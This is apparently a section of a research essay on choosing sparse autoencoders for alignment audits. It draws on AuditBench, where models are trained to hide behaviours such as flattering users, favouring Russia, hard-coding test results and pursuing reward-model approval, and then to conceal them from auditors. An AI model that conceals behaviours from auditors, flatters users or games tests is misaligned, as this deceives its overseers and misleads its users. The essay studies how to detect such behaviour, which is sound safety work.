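Good steering does not guarantee a successful audit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether easily computed scores predict audit success. It compares different kinds of auditing tools, only one of which is an SAE, so it cannot show which SAE metric matters. But it does show how much a tool's performance in isolation can differ from its value to an auditor.

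The benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These range from flattering every user to subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that describe it. The researchers then trained every model to conceal its behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method, so each behaviour appears in four models.

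The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if a judge model decides that any of them captures the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 16 times on each model, for a total of 11,648 audits. Testing 85 SAEs this way would take 76,160 audits.

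| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Bulk text completion | 58.0% |
| Bulk sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Bulk prefilling | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools, none of which reads activations, have the model continue a text outside the chat format, write a message as if it were the user, or continue an answer that someone else has begun. In the bulk versions, a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs and returns all the results. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

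The SAE tool listed the most active latents on 50 general prompts, with their descriptions, after filtering out latents for grammar and lists with no common theme. It gave little benefit on any of the four types of model, but it seemed to help a lot on one model that had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The tool showed latents for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy.

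That explanation is plausible, but the case is weaker evidence than it looks. A gap as large as 8 to 1 would arise by chance in fewer than 2 per cent of comparisons, but this one stood out among the hundreds of comparisons the benchmark allows between a tool and ordinary chat. The researchers had also used this model, along with eleven others, to tune the SAE tool's filter. Other tools did better than the SAE, with an activation oracle succeeding in 14 of 16 runs and two of the bulk tools in 15.

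The tools' effect depended heavily on how a model acquired and concealed its behaviour. On document-trained models with milder concealment training, the five tools that read or change activations raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. With stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points, and by 3.8 points on models trained on conversations. In the hardest group, which combined training on conversations with stronger concealment training, no tool added more than 2.1 points. A metric that predicted success on the easiest models could therefore fail on the hardest, and nobody knows which group future models will resemble.

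### Evidence that the agent could not use

Running thousands of audits is slow, so while developing their tools Sheshadri and colleagues used two quicker, static scores that need no agent. For the first, a model reads all of a tool's output at once and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, which a judge marks the same way as the agent's guesses. For the second, the judge is told the hidden behaviour and decides whether each piece of output is strong evidence for it. The second score is the share of models for which at least a tenth of the output is strong evidence.

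Tools that did well on these scores often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and one of their three explanations is that agents may not use a good tool enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. They also report on Anthropic's blog that agents often used a tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation.

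A tool can also distract an agent from an approach that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. In half of these runs, they tested ideas from the reports that agents with chat alone almost never raised, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Steering towards honesty caused a similar problem, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

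The third explanation is that an agent can have the right evidence and still not guess what it means. One model hard-coded the expected test results when a programming problem was impossible to solve. The SAE showed closely related latents, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents still asked general questions about puzzles and code. The score from an informed judge cannot detect this failure, because the judge is given the answer. An auditor who checks an SAE by looking up latents for an already known behaviour cannot detect it either.

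The gap does not prove that static scores are worthless. The researchers described static tests for ten techniques, a sample that gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.79 or higher. For some tools, the static tests also used different inputs from those behind the results the agent saw. The SAE's static test used one prompt, "What is your goal?", while the agent saw results from 50. The researchers had also tuned their tools to do well on a static score, which may have made that score a worse guide to the tools' value.

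A later tool shows a similar gap. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. With these weights, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models correctly described their behaviour at least some of the time. The agent that used the tool succeeded in 59 per cent of audits, against 53 per cent for the next-best tool in the same experiments and 44 per cent for the best tool that reads activations. Some gap was to be expected, because being right some of the time is a lenient standard, but a developer who looked only at the 50-of-56 result would overestimate the tool's benefit.

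### Reconstruction as a predictor

Natural-language autoencoders offer some evidence on whether reconstruction predicts usefulness. One model describes an activation in words, a second rebuilds the activation from the description, and training minimises the reconstruction error. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder for each of three Claude models and then tested whether the descriptions contained information that the activations should hold.

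Scores on all five tests generally rose with explained variance during training, although some gains were small. On one test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The relation did not hold between models, since the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had the lowest explained variance of the three but scored highest on four of the five tests. This comparison is confounded, because a more capable model may contain more of the information that the tests measure.

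Explained variance can also rise while the descriptions become useless. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text that the second model could still decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both models on ordinary summaries. Explained variance can therefore help a developer follow one training run if someone also reads the descriptions, but it is a poor basis for comparing different models.

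The same researchers audited a model trained to do whatever it believes is favoured by a reward model, which scores answers during training. Agents with the natural-language autoencoder could identify this motive without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help in any configuration. The SAE had latents for some symptoms, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that reward models have known biases. It had been trained only on general text, where that idea may be too rare for the SAE to learn a latent for it. Its reconstruction loss and L0 on such text would not reveal the omission.

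### Combining scores

If single metrics are weak predictors, several together might do better. Suppose someone averages k metrics after putting them on the same scale. If each has a correlation r with usefulness and a correlation ρ with every other metric, the average has a correlation of

R = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Averaging four metrics that each correlate with usefulness at r = 0.3 gives a correlation of 0.6 if the metrics are uncorrelated with each other. If the correlation between metrics (ρ) is 0.44, the average agreement Chanin found between metrics on very different SAEs, the result is only 0.39. If ρ is 0.9, it is 0.31, hardly more than one metric alone. Including useless metrics lowers the correlation. For example, averaging one metric at r = 0.5 with three at r = 0 gives 0.25 if all four are uncorrelated with each other.

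The evidence for averaging from work on clustering is also mixed. Wang and Ye found that averaging over embedding spaces helped one index and hurt another. Averaging helps when the components are at least somewhat valid and make different errors.

Researchers could instead fit weights to trial results, but they would need many trial results. A regression on eight useless metrics across 30 SAEs will by chance explain an average of 8/29, or 28 per cent, of the variation in uplift. Testing the fitted weights on new SAEs would reveal this overfitting.

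Karvonen and colleagues recommend reporting a range of metrics instead of one score, so that users can choose the SAE that suits their task. This makes sense for a public benchmark because its users have different needs. But an auditor with two SAEs and one week still has to decide which SAE to use based on those metrics.

### Checks in order of cost

One way to combine the checks without weights is to apply them in order, from the least to the most resource-intensive, and drop any SAE that fails one. An SAE with a very good reconstruction loss is then still rejected if its latents have no effect on the model. Evidence supports several of the individual checks, but the sequence as a whole is an inference, and nobody appears to have tested whether it picks better SAEs than a random choice would.

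The auditor could first use internal scores to reject any SAE that badly damages the model's predictions or whose latents are mostly dead, though the cutoffs would be guesses. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE, which fits using internal scores as a minimum requirement. Among the SAEs that pass, better reconstruction should count for little, since Matryoshka SAEs recovered known features best in *SynthSAEBench* despite reconstructing poorly.

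The auditor would next run negative controls, computing the same scores for an SAE with random weights and for one trained on a random network. There is good evidence that these controls expose misleading scores, because a random SAE can reach 0.74 on sparse probing. Passing them shows that the SAE has learned something, which may or may not help in an audit.

Label-based scores should use labels as close as possible to what the auditor is looking for. Sparse probing has the best record of tracking known features, but this has not been shown to carry over to hidden behaviours. In the reward-model audit, even a label for chocolate in recipes would not be close enough, because an SAE with a latent for it would pass the test without revealing the motive behind the behaviour. If the auditor suspects worse advice for one group of users, labels for that group and for advice quality are more relevant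 than labels for professions or first letters.

An intervention test checks whether the chosen latents change the model's answers more than random directions of the same length do. The steering experiments support using this test when the auditor wants to change a behaviour or identify its cause. The test matters less when the auditor only wants ideas about what to investigate. In the AI regulation case, the latents were useful because they suggested a topic, which they could have done without controlling the model's answers. Requiring every SAE to pass this test might exclude one that is good for generating ideas.

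Strict checks can reject many useful SAEs. If each of the four checks wrongly rejects 10 per cent of useful SAEs, and the errors are independent, about a third of useful SAEs will fail at least one check. If each wrongly rejects 2 per cent, only about 8 per cent will. Loose thresholds are therefore better, particularly for an auditor who starts with only two candidates.

The last step is a small trial on models whose hidden behaviours the organisers know. One group of auditors uses SAE A, another uses SAE B and a third uses neither. AuditBench gives good reason to run this trial, but a small trial detects only large effects. Each group needs about 167 audits for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 35 to 50 per cent. With 16 audits per group, the difference would have to be nearly 50 percentage points for the same chance. Using AI agents as auditors makes the larger number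 practical, though the result then applies to agents. The audits should cover several behaviours and training methods so that the result does not depend on one unusually easy model.
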